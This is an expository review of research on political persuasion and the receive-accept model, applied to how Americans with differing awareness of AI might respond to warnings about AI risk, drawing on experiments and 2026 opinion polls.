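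An illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may care a great deal about AI but know little about how it works, while a technician who maintains servers for an AI company may know a lot but not care. A knowledge quiz would classify the illustrator as persuadable and the technician as resistant, although the illustrator might be far harder to win over. Still, her anger would not help her answer a technical argument about how models behave in safety tests.

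Visser and colleagues point out that people may adjust their opinion each time they hear something relevant and then forget the details, which is another reason to be careful with quizzes. Tom could have formed his impression of AI from three years of headlines and be unable to recall any of them. A researcher who quizzed him would then underestimate the weight of his prior.

Most of the evidence that knowledge makes opinions stable is also correlational. Visser and colleagues note that caring about politics could lead people to learn more and cause other differences between the informed and the uninformed. If opinions are stable mainly because people care, teaching Irene about AI would not by itself make her new opinion last.

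### When uninformed people stay where they are

A person with little to unlearn may still fail to learn from a message. Prior knowledge helps people pick out a message's main point, draw the right conclusions from it and remember it, according to Visser and colleagues. If Irene follows so little of the broadcast that it carries a weight of only 0.1 for her, she moves about 4.5 points, slightly less than Nadia. A warning that depends on terms such as "alignment" or "model weights" could easily have this result.

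A poorly informed person may also understand the message and not care about it. Visser and colleagues argue that knowledge enables people to form a judgment or act on it, but that they also need a motive. By the early 1990s, American public health campaigns had taught nearly every adult what AIDS was and how to avoid it, but had almost no reliable effect on behavior.

Visser and colleagues review several studies that fit poorly with the claim that uninformed people are easy to persuade. When Americans were asked six factual questions about welfare, only 3 percent answered more than half correctly, yet giving people the correct facts did not change which welfare policies they preferred. In an experiment on electricity, only about 30 percent of participants knew that coal was then the main source of American power. Accurate information about costs and pollution raised support for coal from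 11 to 21 percent and lowered support for solar power from 19 to 13 percent, changes that Visser and colleagues consider modest.

A more intensive attempt took place in Austin, Texas, in 1996, when nearly 500 citizens spent a weekend reading briefings, questioning experts and debating in small groups. Researchers measured 81 opinions before and after the weekend, and only 20 changed by a statistically significant amount across the whole group.

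Defenders of the Bayesian view can reasonably reply that the formula predicts changes in belief, whereas these studies mostly measured policy preferences. People might oppose welfare spending for reasons unrelated to its cost or who receives it, in which case correcting their figures gives them no reason to change sides. The Austin participants also heard arguments on several sides, which may have moved different people in opposite directions. A warning about AI usually states its conclusion and argues in one direction, so it has a better chance of changing opinions than a fact sheet. But these studies rule out the simple idea that people who know little will support whatever policy the facts seem to favor.

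### What forced exposure leaves out

Most persuasion experiments use forced exposure, which means they give participants the message whether or not they would have come across it in daily life. This lets researchers measure the effect of the message itself, but it also removes most of the reception step. The table adds the chances of reception from the earlier worked example to the Bayesian figures.

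| | People like Irene | People like Tom | People like Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift if the message reaches them | 25 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Chance that it reaches them | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average shift after the broadcast | 2.5 points | 5 points | 4.5 points |

A pollster who interviewed all three groups after the broadcast would correctly conclude that moderately attentive people had changed most. An experimenter who played the clip to everyone would find, also correctly, that people like Irene had changed five times as much as people like Nadia.

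So an experiment in which the least informed change their views most does not refute the idea of a persuadable middle. When everyone is made to see the message, the peak in opinion change among the moderately informed should shrink or vanish even if the receive-accept model is correct. If a peak still appeared, the most likely explanation would be that the least informed saw the message but did not understand it.

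A forced-exposure experiment can still show how acceptance varies with awareness. To predict a broadcast's effect, researchers also need to know who would see it. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticizes most research on online propaganda and targeted advertising for measuring a message's effect on each person who sees it but neglecting how many people do.

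### Experiments that let people choose

In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson let some participants switch between political programs and entertainment, as they could at home, while others had to watch an assigned program. The political programs had less effect when people could change the channel, partly because viewers with little interest in politics switched to something else. Regular cable news viewers already held strong views, and the programs they preferred did little to change them.

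We would expect this if the people who are easiest to persuade are also the quickest to leave. But an average across everyone who had a choice cannot show how the people who left would have responded if they had stayed. To investigate this, de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, asked participants which outlet they would prefer, then let one randomly selected group choose an outlet and assigned the others an outlet at random. By comparing people with the same preferences across the two groups, they could estimate how partisan media affects people who would normally avoid it. They found that it could influence both its regular audience and people who would not have chosen it.

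Several of the same researchers later repeated the design over a longer period. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 7,393 Americans in November 2017 and invited them back one and two weeks later. Half could choose between an MSNBC article in favor of legalizing marijuana, a Fox News article against it and an article about grocery shopping, and the other half were assigned one at random. The assigned articles still seemed to influence their readers' opinions a week later, even though those people had been free to read whatever they liked in the meantime. Two more experiments, on breaking up large technology companies, also found effects that lasted about a week, though not on every measure.

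Based on earlier research, Baum and colleagues expected the largest effects among people who had seen little partisan media before, as the Bayesian account predicts. They also wanted to know whether the effects of repeated messages add up, but calculated that a reliable test would need an unrealistic number of participants, and that comparing different kinds of people would need even more. They mention earlier work in which persuasion wore off mainly in certain groups, including people with moderate political knowledge. If that is common, Tom might change his mind after the broadcast and change it back by the weekend.

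All these designs depend on knowing what people would have watched, and people don't always describe their habits accurately. Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, in *Media Measurement Matters*, compared what participants said they preferred with records of what they actually consumed. The stated preferences suggested that outlets from the opposing side might persuade people, but the records suggested that partisan media had little effect on people with strongly one-sided news habits, and that any effect came mostly from outlets they already agreed with. If Irene told a researcher that she would choose the news but then watched a cooking show, the researcher would put her in the wrong group.

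### From the survey to the real world

Messages that work under forced exposure often have much less effect outside it. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Their nine new experiments gave the same average. Messages on a less familiar subject might have more effect, since voters in a general election already know a good deal about the candidates and have a party to guide them.

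Campaigns have also tried to reach less informed voters directly. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an $8.9 million program that showed social media advertisements to moderate- and low-information voters for eight months before the 2020 election. The program had no detectable effect on average turnout. The researchers measured turnout but not opinions, which the advertisements could still have changed.

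Research on persuasion by AI chatbots has the same difficulty. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) applied Zaller's two steps to chatbot persuasion in experiments with 10,417 people. In the first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained five weeks later. Participants could not choose whether to see the message, and the researchers had told them to pay close attention to the video.

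Chen and colleagues then asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of such an effect would survive if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median answer was 14 percent, which would reduce a 5-point effect to 0.7 points. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, which suggests that even specialists cannot reliably predict an advertisement's effect from a survey result.

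Chatbots face a further obstacle, because people have to agree to talk to them. When the researchers advertised through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered a dollar for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. If each conversation had the full 5-point effect, the advertisement would have changed the minds of about 4 in 10,000 people who saw it. People who accept an invitation to discuss politics with a machine are also unlikely to resemble Irene.

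Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 for each person they persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements. That comparison depends heavily on how they adjusted for forced exposure. They reduced the advertisements' effect to 1 percent of the survey result, the lowest estimate any of the experts gave, but did not reduce the chatbots' effect. At the experts' median estimate of 14 percent, the advertisements would cost about $7 per person persuaded.

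Newer systems are more persuasive once a conversation begins. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots from four companies persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did when exposure was controlled. Greater persuasiveness makes people more likely to accept the messages they receive, but it doesn't bring more people into the conversation.

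Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, argue that results from controlled exposure "do not necessarily generalize" to real campaigns, because people can refuse to take part or think badly of whoever contacted them. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue they cared about, then described a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. People found the approach less acceptable and thought worse of the organization when it used a chatbot instead of a human, but they were no less willing to take part. Average willingness was slightly below the midpoint of the scale in both countries, whether the campaign used a human or a chatbot.

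This experiment did not measure persuasion, and its participants were reacting to a description of a conversation about an issue on which they already had strong feelings. It is therefore weak evidence of how Irene would respond to a warning on a subject she has never considered. One result may still apply to her. In the United Kingdom, the more people tended to avoid political conversations, the more willing they were to talk with a chatbot relative to a human campaigner. The American results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. Someone who would refuse to talk to a canvasser might be a little more willing to ask a chatbot about AI.

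## The view that attention makes little difference to persuasion

Some political scientists expect Irene, Tom and Nadia to respond to the warning in much the same way once they have heard it. They think nearly everyone who takes in a message moves a little in its direction, whether or not they follow politics. Attention still affects who hears the warning, so the view concerns only whether people accept a message they have received.

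### Similar responses to the same message

Much of the evidence comes from the political scientist Alexander Coppock. His *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016) reports 20 survey experiments from 2014 and 2015, 15 of which repeated other scholars' designs. They covered subjects such as gun control, free trade and mental illness. In a typical experiment, Coppock showed a message, such as an opinion article or a video, to a randomly chosen group and compared their answers with those of people who had not seen it. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations, which he likened to moving from 2 to 2.5 on a seven-point scale.

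Coppock estimated each message's effect separately among people with and without a college degree. The messages that moved one group most also tended to move the other most (a correlation of 0.95), although the two groups' opinions without the messages were only weakly correlated (0.29). The correlation between the messages' effects on Democrats and on Republicans was 0.86.

A correlation this high shows that both groups followed the messages, but not that they moved equally far. If every message had moved graduates exactly half as far as everyone else, the correlation would still have been 1. Coppock's plots do resemble what equal effects would produce, which is better evidence for his conclusion. But he used education as a stand-in for political attention, and many graduates ignore politics.

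Another of Coppock's experiments compared ordinary Americans with people who work in politics. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock 2021), a draft of a book that drew on 23 experiments, describes how he and two colleagues tested a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat income tax. They gave the article to some members of an online sample of 860 people and of a sample of 518 policy professionals, including journalists, lawyers and Washington staffers. The article had the following effects on support for a flat tax, measured on a seven-point scale.

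| | Online sample | Policy professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 1.13 points | 0.52 points |
| Democrats | 0.54 points | 0.29 points |

Coppock emphasized that all four groups moved toward the article's position. But the professionals moved only about half as far as the online sample, and their shift faded faster over the next ten days. The samples were too small to rule out equal effects within either party. Still, the Bayesian account predicts a gap in this direction, because policy professionals had probably heard the case for a flat tax before.

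The disagreement is partly about what counts as a similar effect. Coppock distinguished a strong claim, that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak claim, that it does not push some people toward a view and others away from it. He thought the strong claim was easy to refute, but the differences between groups were rarely large enough to matter politically. His experiments support the weak claim well. But a campaigner choosing an audience might care a great deal whether one group moves twice as far as another.

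Advertising experiments have found even smaller effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed ratings of the candidate it featured or attacked by 0.056 points on the survey's scale. It changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

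Coppock and his colleagues compared these effects by party and by whether people lived in a closely contested state, but not by political knowledge. The differences they found were small, although the evidence that effects were equal is weaker than the article first suggested. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the p-value for differences in the effect on vote choice from 0.96 to 0.0961. (A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the effects were really equal.) The matching test for candidate ratings detected differences, with a p-value of 0.0002.

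The small average still limits how persuadable a middle group could have been. If only the middle third of voters had responded to the advertisements, and nobody had moved the other way, an average of 0.7 points would mean that third moved by about 2 points.

### Does it matter how firmly people hold their views?

Coppock explained his results with the same Bayesian averaging that predicts a larger shift for Irene than for Nadia. The formula gives equal shifts only if people start equally far from the message and their prior beliefs have similar weight. His results are therefore consistent with it, and may mean that graduates and other people seldom differ in prior weight as much as Nadia and Irene do.

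He could not check this directly, because he thought researchers lacked the tools to measure how strongly each person held a prior belief. Instead, he compared people on different sides of an issue. In one experiment, 683 supporters and opponents of the death penalty each read two randomly assigned research summaries. Some read two studies that found the death penalty reduced crime, and others read two that found it increased crime. Belief in deterrence differed between these two conditions by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike.

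The same difference in evidence changed support for the death penalty itself less evenly, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.22 among opponents. An opponent who thinks executions are wrong in principle might accept that they deter murder and still oppose them.

Coppock found a similar direction of change in an experiment on the minimum wage. Videos in favor of a higher minimum wage raised the amount that supporters, opponents and people with moderate or mixed views thought it should be, and videos against an increase lowered that amount. But people can hold moderate views firmly. Someone can be certain, for example, that the minimum wage should stay where it is.

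Research that measured attitude strength more directly has produced mixed results. In *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (2021), Druckman reviewed evidence that people are generally harder to persuade when they are certain of their view or consider it important. He cited his own earlier work with Nelson on campaign finance reform, in which messages had less influence on people with stronger prior attitudes. But he also cited a 2020 article by Guess and Coppock, who found persuasion on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty regardless of how important or extreme people's attitudes were. Druckman considered it unsettled how much prior attitudes affect persuasion.

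He also suggested that political sophistication usually affects persuasion indirectly, through factors such as how much effort people put into judging a message, what they want to believe and how strong their attitudes are. If so, two people with equally firm views might respond alike even if only one of them follows politics. Knowledge would predict persuasion only where it came with differences in one of these factors.

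### The Canadian free trade election

In experiments, researchers make sure everyone receives the message. Dobrzynska and Blais used the 1988 Canadian election to study reception and acceptance separately in a real campaign. The Conservative government supported a free trade agreement with the United States, and the Liberals and the New Democratic Party opposed it. Interviewers questioned about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days, 3,609 people in all.

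Dobrzynska and Blais counted a voter as having received the parties' messages if she knew that the Conservatives wanted closer ties with the United States and that the other two parties did not. Among the most aware third of voters, 65 percent knew this, compared with 30 percent of the least aware third. The gap did not grow detectably during the campaign. Attention therefore made a large difference to whether voters received the messages, as Zaller's model predicts.

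Attention made much less difference to acceptance. Dobrzynska and Blais used a statistical model to estimate the probability that voters who had received the messages and leaned against closer ties would support the agreement at the start and end of the campaign.

| Awareness | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| High | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

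Support fell least among the most aware voters, but they also had the least to lose. In every group, nearly all of the initial support had gone by election day. Awareness also did not strengthen the link between voters' general leanings and their opinion of the agreement, contrary to the central prediction of Zaller's resistance axiom.

Dobrzynska and Blais noted that their result agreed with Paul Goren's 2004 article, *Political Sophistication and Policy Reasoning*. Goren examined thirteen cases and concluded that sophistication affects how people connect their values to policies less often than scholars had assumed. This is evidence against one of the model's assumptions, although connecting values closely to opinions is different from changing an opinion after receiving a message.

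The survey interviewed different people each day, so it could not track how any one person's opinion changed. Dobrzynska and Blais also classified voters partly by whether they wanted closer ties with the United States, a view that the campaign could have changed. A voter who turned against the agreement might also have started to favor more distant ties, and so joined the group that leaned against it. That would exaggerate the fall in support. The problem is less serious because Dobrzynska and Blais reported similar results when they classified voters by party alone.

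Even if acceptance was nearly equal, the campaign could have had unequal effects. Suppose that, among voters who leaned against closer ties, 65 percent of the highly aware and 30 percent of the least aware received the messages. Multiplying these shares by the drops in the table gives an average drop of about 36 points among the highly aware and 20 points among the least aware. This assumes that voters who missed the messages did not change their minds for other reasons. So attention could strongly affect whose opinions a campaign changes even if it has little effect on how people respond to a message.

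### Can any result count against the model?

Dobrzynska and Blais's complaint that the model is too flexible applies to their own result. They assumed that the messages were intense and evenly balanced, but that the agreement was technical and unfamiliar. They expected the unfamiliarity to offset the intensity, so that awareness would still matter. A defender of the model could explain that result by deciding afterward that the issue had been familiar.

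The best reply is that Zaller wrote in 1992, long before their test, that awareness should increase resistance only when an issue's significance is partly obscure. By the end of the 1988 campaign, the party leaders had argued about free trade for weeks, so a voter hardly needed to follow politics closely to know which side her party was on.

The way Dobrzynska and Blais measured reception strengthens this reply. They studied acceptance only among voters who could name the parties' positions, and Zaller thought aware people used this kind of information to resist opposing arguments. The less aware voters in the analysis also had this information, so the finding that they resisted as well as anyone else is compatible with his axiom.

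But the reply makes the model less useful. Zaller thought obscurity was extremely common in politics, whereas Dobrzynska and Blais argued that a theory of public opinion should work especially well when opinion decides something important. If awareness stops mattering once an issue dominates an election, the model is least able to explain resistance in the campaigns people care about most.

A test on AI could avoid the argument by measuring how obscure the parties' positions are, which would make a failed prediction harder to explain away. Before a campaign began, researchers could ask people which party favored stricter rules on AI companies. If only highly aware people knew, the model would predict that partisan resistance increases with awareness. If almost everyone or almost nobody knew, awareness should make little difference to that resistance.

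### Why informed and uninformed groups move together

Surveys over several decades provide another reason to doubt that attention matters much. Enns used American surveys from 1972 to 2004 to track what political scientists call policy mood, the public's general preference for more or less government. He combined 31 questions, on subjects from taxes to school busing, and divided people by their scores on a vocabulary test. Over time, the moods of the highest and lowest groups correlated at 0.71, and those of the highest and middle groups at 0.92. Coppock collected 31 studies and counts 30 in which the opinions of different groups moved in parallel. One of the 30 is a 2008 article by Enns and Paul Kellstedt that also examined policy mood, by education and sophistication.

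To check whether a few well-informed people had produced the lowest group's movement while everyone else answered at random, Enns divided people without a high school diploma by the last grade they had completed. The mood of those who had not finished seventh grade closely followed that of the whole group, with a correlation of 0.89. The relationship weakened substantially only among people who had not finished sixth grade, 1.9 percent of those surveyed.

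He explains this by arguing that opinion depends on the balance of messages people receive, not the number. Suppose the news contains 20 messages in favor of a policy and 10 against, and each has a 10% chance of reaching Irene and a 90% chance of reaching Nadia. On average, Irene receives two messages in favor and one against, and Nadia receives 18 in favor and nine against, so the balance is two to one for both. If the news turns against the policy, the balance shifts for both of them.

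Irene can receive these messages without learning many facts. Enns gives an example from 2006, when American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Many people who heard the news had never heard of him or soon forgot his name, but the headlines still gave them the impression that the war was going better.

With so few messages, however, Irene's opinion could easily move the wrong way. If she received three of the 30 messages at random, there would be about a one in four chance that most of them opposed the policy. Across thousands of people like her, these errors would largely cancel out, and the group's average opinion would still follow the news. So the average opinion of an uninformed group can shift much as an informed group's does, even though its individual members are much less predictable.

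The argument also requires enough coverage for some of it to reach people who pay little attention. If the news contained only five messages about a danger from AI, and each had a 10 percent chance of reaching Irene, she would have a 59 percent chance of receiving none. Enns applied his theory to subjects that are regularly in the news, such as welfare, defense and the economy. A new and specialized debate may not get enough coverage.

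Enns re-examined Vietnam, one of Zaller's best-known cases. Zaller had surveys taken two years apart, and he thought the least informed responded late to changes in the news. Enns used 41 Gallup polls that asked whether people approved of the president's handling of the war. Approval among people with only an elementary school education closely followed approval among those with some college education (a correlation of 0.87). In a more detailed analysis of 1966 and 1967, changes in the balance of news about Vietnam predicted changes in approval at least as well among the less educated as among the more educated.

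This is good evidence against a delay of two years, but the analysis used only 14 observations and measured approval of the president's performance, not support for the war. The record on welfare is longer. As news coverage of welfare became more negative in the early 1990s, support for spending on it fell among both college graduates and people without a high school diploma.

Parallel trends cannot show that the same messages persuaded each group equally. An earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019) gives several reasons. Many things besides the news change over time for everyone, and different groups may see different coverage. When a survey questions new people each year, researchers also cannot tell whether people changed their minds or the group's membership changed. This last problem affects Enns's data, because the share of Americans without a high school diploma shrank over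 the period.

Enns found that policy mood became more conservative when inflation rose, at every level of education. But people notice higher prices whenever they buy groceries, so they don't need to follow the news to respond to them. They get no such everyday evidence of the danger of losing control of AI.

### Could these studies have found a persuadable middle?

Most of this evidence would not reveal a peak in persuadability among moderately attentive people even if one existed. Coppock's main comparison was between people with and without a college degree. If moderately attentive people were twice as persuadable as everyone else, and half of them had degrees, they would raise the average equally in both groups, and the two groups would look equally persuadable.

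Dobrzynska and Blais did not separately estimate the middle-awareness row in the table from the Canadian election. Their model included only a straight-line relationship between awareness and the change in opinion (on the logistic scale), so the middle row was almost bound to fall between the other two. Enns did estimate separate trends for low, middle and high groups, but the correlation between these trends would be the same even if the middle group had moved twice as far as the others each time.

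Coppock's death penalty experiment left out most of the uncommitted people who might have formed a persuadable middle. He first surveyed 1,659 people, then invited only the 933 who clearly and consistently supported or opposed the death penalty. That choice suited his purpose, which was to test whether evidence drives opposing camps further apart.

Sample size is another obstacle. An experiment might show half of its 1,000 participants a message with Coppock's average effect of 0.21 standard deviations. If the middle third by awareness moved twice as far as the other two thirds, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 5,700 people. Combining many experiments would help only if they all measured awareness in at least three levels.

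Coppock's best evidence against a peak comes from an experiment on the Patriot Act, the antiterrorism law that Congress passed in 2001. Some people read six arguments for the law and others read six against it, and their average views then differed by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. Coppock analyzed the results with a flexible statistical method that can detect a peak in the middle as well as a straight line. The estimated effect was close to the average at each of five levels of education, from less than high school to graduate school, and was similar across parties and age groups. The method shrinks differences between groups to avoid false discoveries, so it could have missed a modest peak, but it should have detected a large one related to education.

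This counts against the idea that attentive people are much harder to persuade once they have received a message. It does not show that everyone would respond equally outside an experiment, because forced exposure removes most differences in who receives the message. If everyone who received a warning about AI accepted it equally readily, the most attentive people would still change their views most as a group, because more of them would receive it.

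## Who is moderately informed, undecided or weakly committed on AI risk

Researchers have to sort people into at least three groups before they can find a peak in the middle, and decide what "the middle" means. On AI risk it could mean people who know a moderate amount, people who answer "not sure", people who hold their view weakly, or people who balance hopes against fears. Tom fits all four definitions. He sees headlines, sometimes tells pollsters that he doesn't know, changes his answer from month to month and has reasons on both sides. Other people in the middle may fit only some of these definitions.

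A person can easily belong to just one of these groups. A pharmacist who has read a moderate amount about AI risk may be certain the danger is serious and intend to vote on it. A mathematician who has followed the arguments for fifteen years may answer "not sure" because she is convinced nobody can know yet. A retired roofer who has heard almost nothing about AI risk may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, then say the opposite a month later. A radiologist who works with AI every day may expect it to save many lives and cause at least one disaster, and hold both views firmly.

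The receive-accept model often predicts the most change among people who are both moderately informed and weakly committed. The mathematician and the radiologist are neither, so a campaign that targeted undecided or ambivalent people as persuadable would waste effort on them.

### How much people say they have heard

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 (*Americans and AI 2026*). Forty-eight percent said they had heard or read a lot about AI, 48 percent a little and 3 percent nothing at all. The share who had heard a lot was only 26 percent in December 2022. It rose seven points from each survey to the next until 2025 and then barely changed, although Pew also shortened the question in 2026 (Pew Research Center, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026).

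Pew's middle answer, "a little", covers a wide range. The surveys in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered five answers instead of three. In February and March, 34 percent of adults said they had heard "a moderate amount" about AI and 18 percent "a little". If people ranked themselves the same way in both surveys, about three in five of those who told Pew "a little" would have told Annenberg "a moderate amount". In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people to rate their own knowledge, and 31 percent claimed "a good amount", 34 percent "just some" and 19 percent "hardly anything". By their own account, about a third of Americans are moderately informed about AI.

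Gottfried and colleagues also broke down people's expectations for AI's effect on society over the next 20 years by how much they had heard.

| Heard about AI | Not sure | Negative | Equally positive and negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 8% | 39% | 32% | 20% |
| A little | 16% | 41% | 31% | 13% |
| Nothing at all | 50% | 25% | 14% | 10% |

People who had heard a lot about AI were half as likely to be unsure as people who had heard a little, and somewhat more likely to be optimistic. The two groups were about equally likely to be pessimistic or to expect a balance of good and bad. Hearing more about AI seems to go with having an opinion, but it is a poor predictor of whether that opinion is a worried one.

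The bottom row rests on only 127 people and has a margin of error of 10 points. Pew's three answers are a poor basis for testing the persuadable middle because nearly everyone falls into the top two groups. Comparing those two groups could show that one moved further than the other, but not whether movement peaks at middling awareness or steadily rises or falls as awareness increases.

### People who answer "not sure"

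The number of people counted as undecided depends heavily on whether the poll offers "not sure" as an answer. In February, Gottfried and colleagues offered it when they asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-three percent said too quickly, 2 percent too slowly, 19 percent about right and 16 percent not sure. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said too quickly, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 percent said "about right", which leaves about 1 percent with no answer.

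The two polls found almost the same share of people saying AI was moving too fast. One explanation is that undecided people, when they have to choose, tend to say the pace is about right or even too slow. This is only a guess, because the polls were worded differently and news in the seven months between them could have changed people's views.

A comparison within one survey is more reliable. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, and 14 percent chose "not sure." The same survey asked whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI without offering that option, and only 1 percent gave no answer. Pollsters can therefore miss most undecided respondents by not offering "not sure" as an answer.

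The share of people with no opinion also depends on what they are asked, because it is easier to say how concerned you are than to weigh one thing against another. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 25 percent were not, leaving about 2 percent with no opinion. But 13 percent had no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 12 percent had none on whether they worried more about people misusing AI or AI agents acting on their own.

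The percentages in Pew's table imply that, of the people who were unsure about AI's effect on society, about 59 percent had heard a little about AI, 30 percent had heard a lot and 11 percent had heard nothing. Among people aged 65 and over, 21 percent were unsure, compared with 8 percent of people under 30. Among people with lower incomes, 19 percent were unsure, compared with 8 percent of people with upper incomes. If undecided people responded unusually strongly to a warning, their age or income might explain it just as well as their indecision.

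### People who balance hopes and fears

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that in June, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. The equally concerned and excited share fell from 46 percent in December 2022 to 36 percent in summer 2023 and has hardly changed since.

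The size of this group differs in other polls. In February, 31 percent of Pew's respondents expected AI to bring society equal amounts of good and bad. YouGov (2026) found 27 percent in March, and Annenberg found 35 percent in June and July when it asked about the next ten years.

Pew's June survey offered no answer for indifference, so some of the 37 percent who chose "equally concerned and excited" may have felt neither. In the February survey, which included "not sure" as an option, only 14 percent of people who had heard nothing about AI chose the balanced answer. This suggests that most people without feelings either way choose another answer when they have one.

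The balanced answer also misses people whose mixed feelings lean one way. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 to rate AI's risks and benefits separately. About 86 percent thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society and 75 percent thought it would be at least somewhat beneficial, so at least 61 percent must have thought it would be both. Annenberg similarly found that 57 percent of Americans expected AI to help medical research but only 17 percent expected its overall effect on the country to be positive, so at least 40 percent must have expected a medical benefit without expecting a positive effect overall.

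In the Ontario election study, the voters who responded to the campaign were those who had mixed reasons and were well informed. If AI is similar, the persuadable group could be much larger than the roughly one third who call themselves evenly balanced. But Eom and colleagues measured whether people saw reasons on each side, not how evenly those reasons balanced. A woman who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and somewhat useful would count among the 61 percent, and new arguments might not change her view much.

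### People who hold their views weakly

Americans seem, on the surface, to have made up their minds about AI risk. Quinnipiac found that 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards even if these delayed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

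None of this shows how firmly people hold these views. Thirty-five percent told Quinnipiac that they were "somewhat concerned" about human survival, but someone who has thought carefully about the danger and decided that it deserves some concern may not be easy to persuade.

How important voters consider AI is a better guide to how committed they are. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters, or about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, left AI off the list. Most of the voters who did name AI didn't think extinction likely, so they must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

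The title overstates the result, because a voter can care about AI and still rank it below prices and health care. Some may have ranked it low because they thought politicians could do nothing about it. Still, people who really expected extinction would presumably rank it near the top, so many of these voters probably gave an answer that has little influence on the rest of their thinking.

Another test is whether people give the same answer twice. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The correlation between their two answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for whether they supported new data centers in their area. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that about 72 percent of people would be on the same side of the average both times, compared with 50 percent by chance.

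For the policy questions that Converse studied, the figure was about 65 percent over two years. Answers usually change more over longer gaps, so views on AI after four months don't look much firmer than the ones he examined. Annenberg's figure also slightly overstates stability because it covers only the 1,089 people who gave a rating both times, which leaves out most of those without a view.

Zaller and Feldman described this kind of instability. Individual answers changed a good deal, but the share who expected a negative effect barely changed, from 42 percent in the spring to 39 percent in the summer, a difference that chance could explain.

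Opinion did move on data centers. Opposition to building one nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, while support fell from 21 to 14 percent and the share who neither supported nor opposed one fell from 30 to 25 percent. The net loss was larger among supporters than in the neutral group, although some supporters may have become neutral as neutral people became opponents. Opposition rose by 11 or 12 points among people who never used AI, those who used it a little and those who used it often, which fits the view that most people respond alike. But AI use is a rough proxy for awareness, some people moved between the usage groups, and a nearby data center is much easier to picture than a system escaping human control.

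### Has someone who has heard "a little" heard about AI risk?

Pew's question about awareness of AI doesn't mention danger, so someone who answers "a little" may know only that their daughter uses ChatGPT for homework. When Pew asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29 percent named chatbots, 8 percent named robots or science fiction, and 4 percent gave a negative view of AI instead of naming a technology.

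The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of threats to human survival, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts them as aware of AI risk if they name AI, robots or computers. The share who did rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in its latest survey in 2026. The surveys use small online samples of 300 people, and the organization puts little weight on the exact figure, but chance would not usually produce a ten-point rise in under a year.

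Even if the 34 percent is accurate, it doesn't show what people who have heard a little know, because everyone who named AI could in principle be among the 48 percent who have heard a lot.

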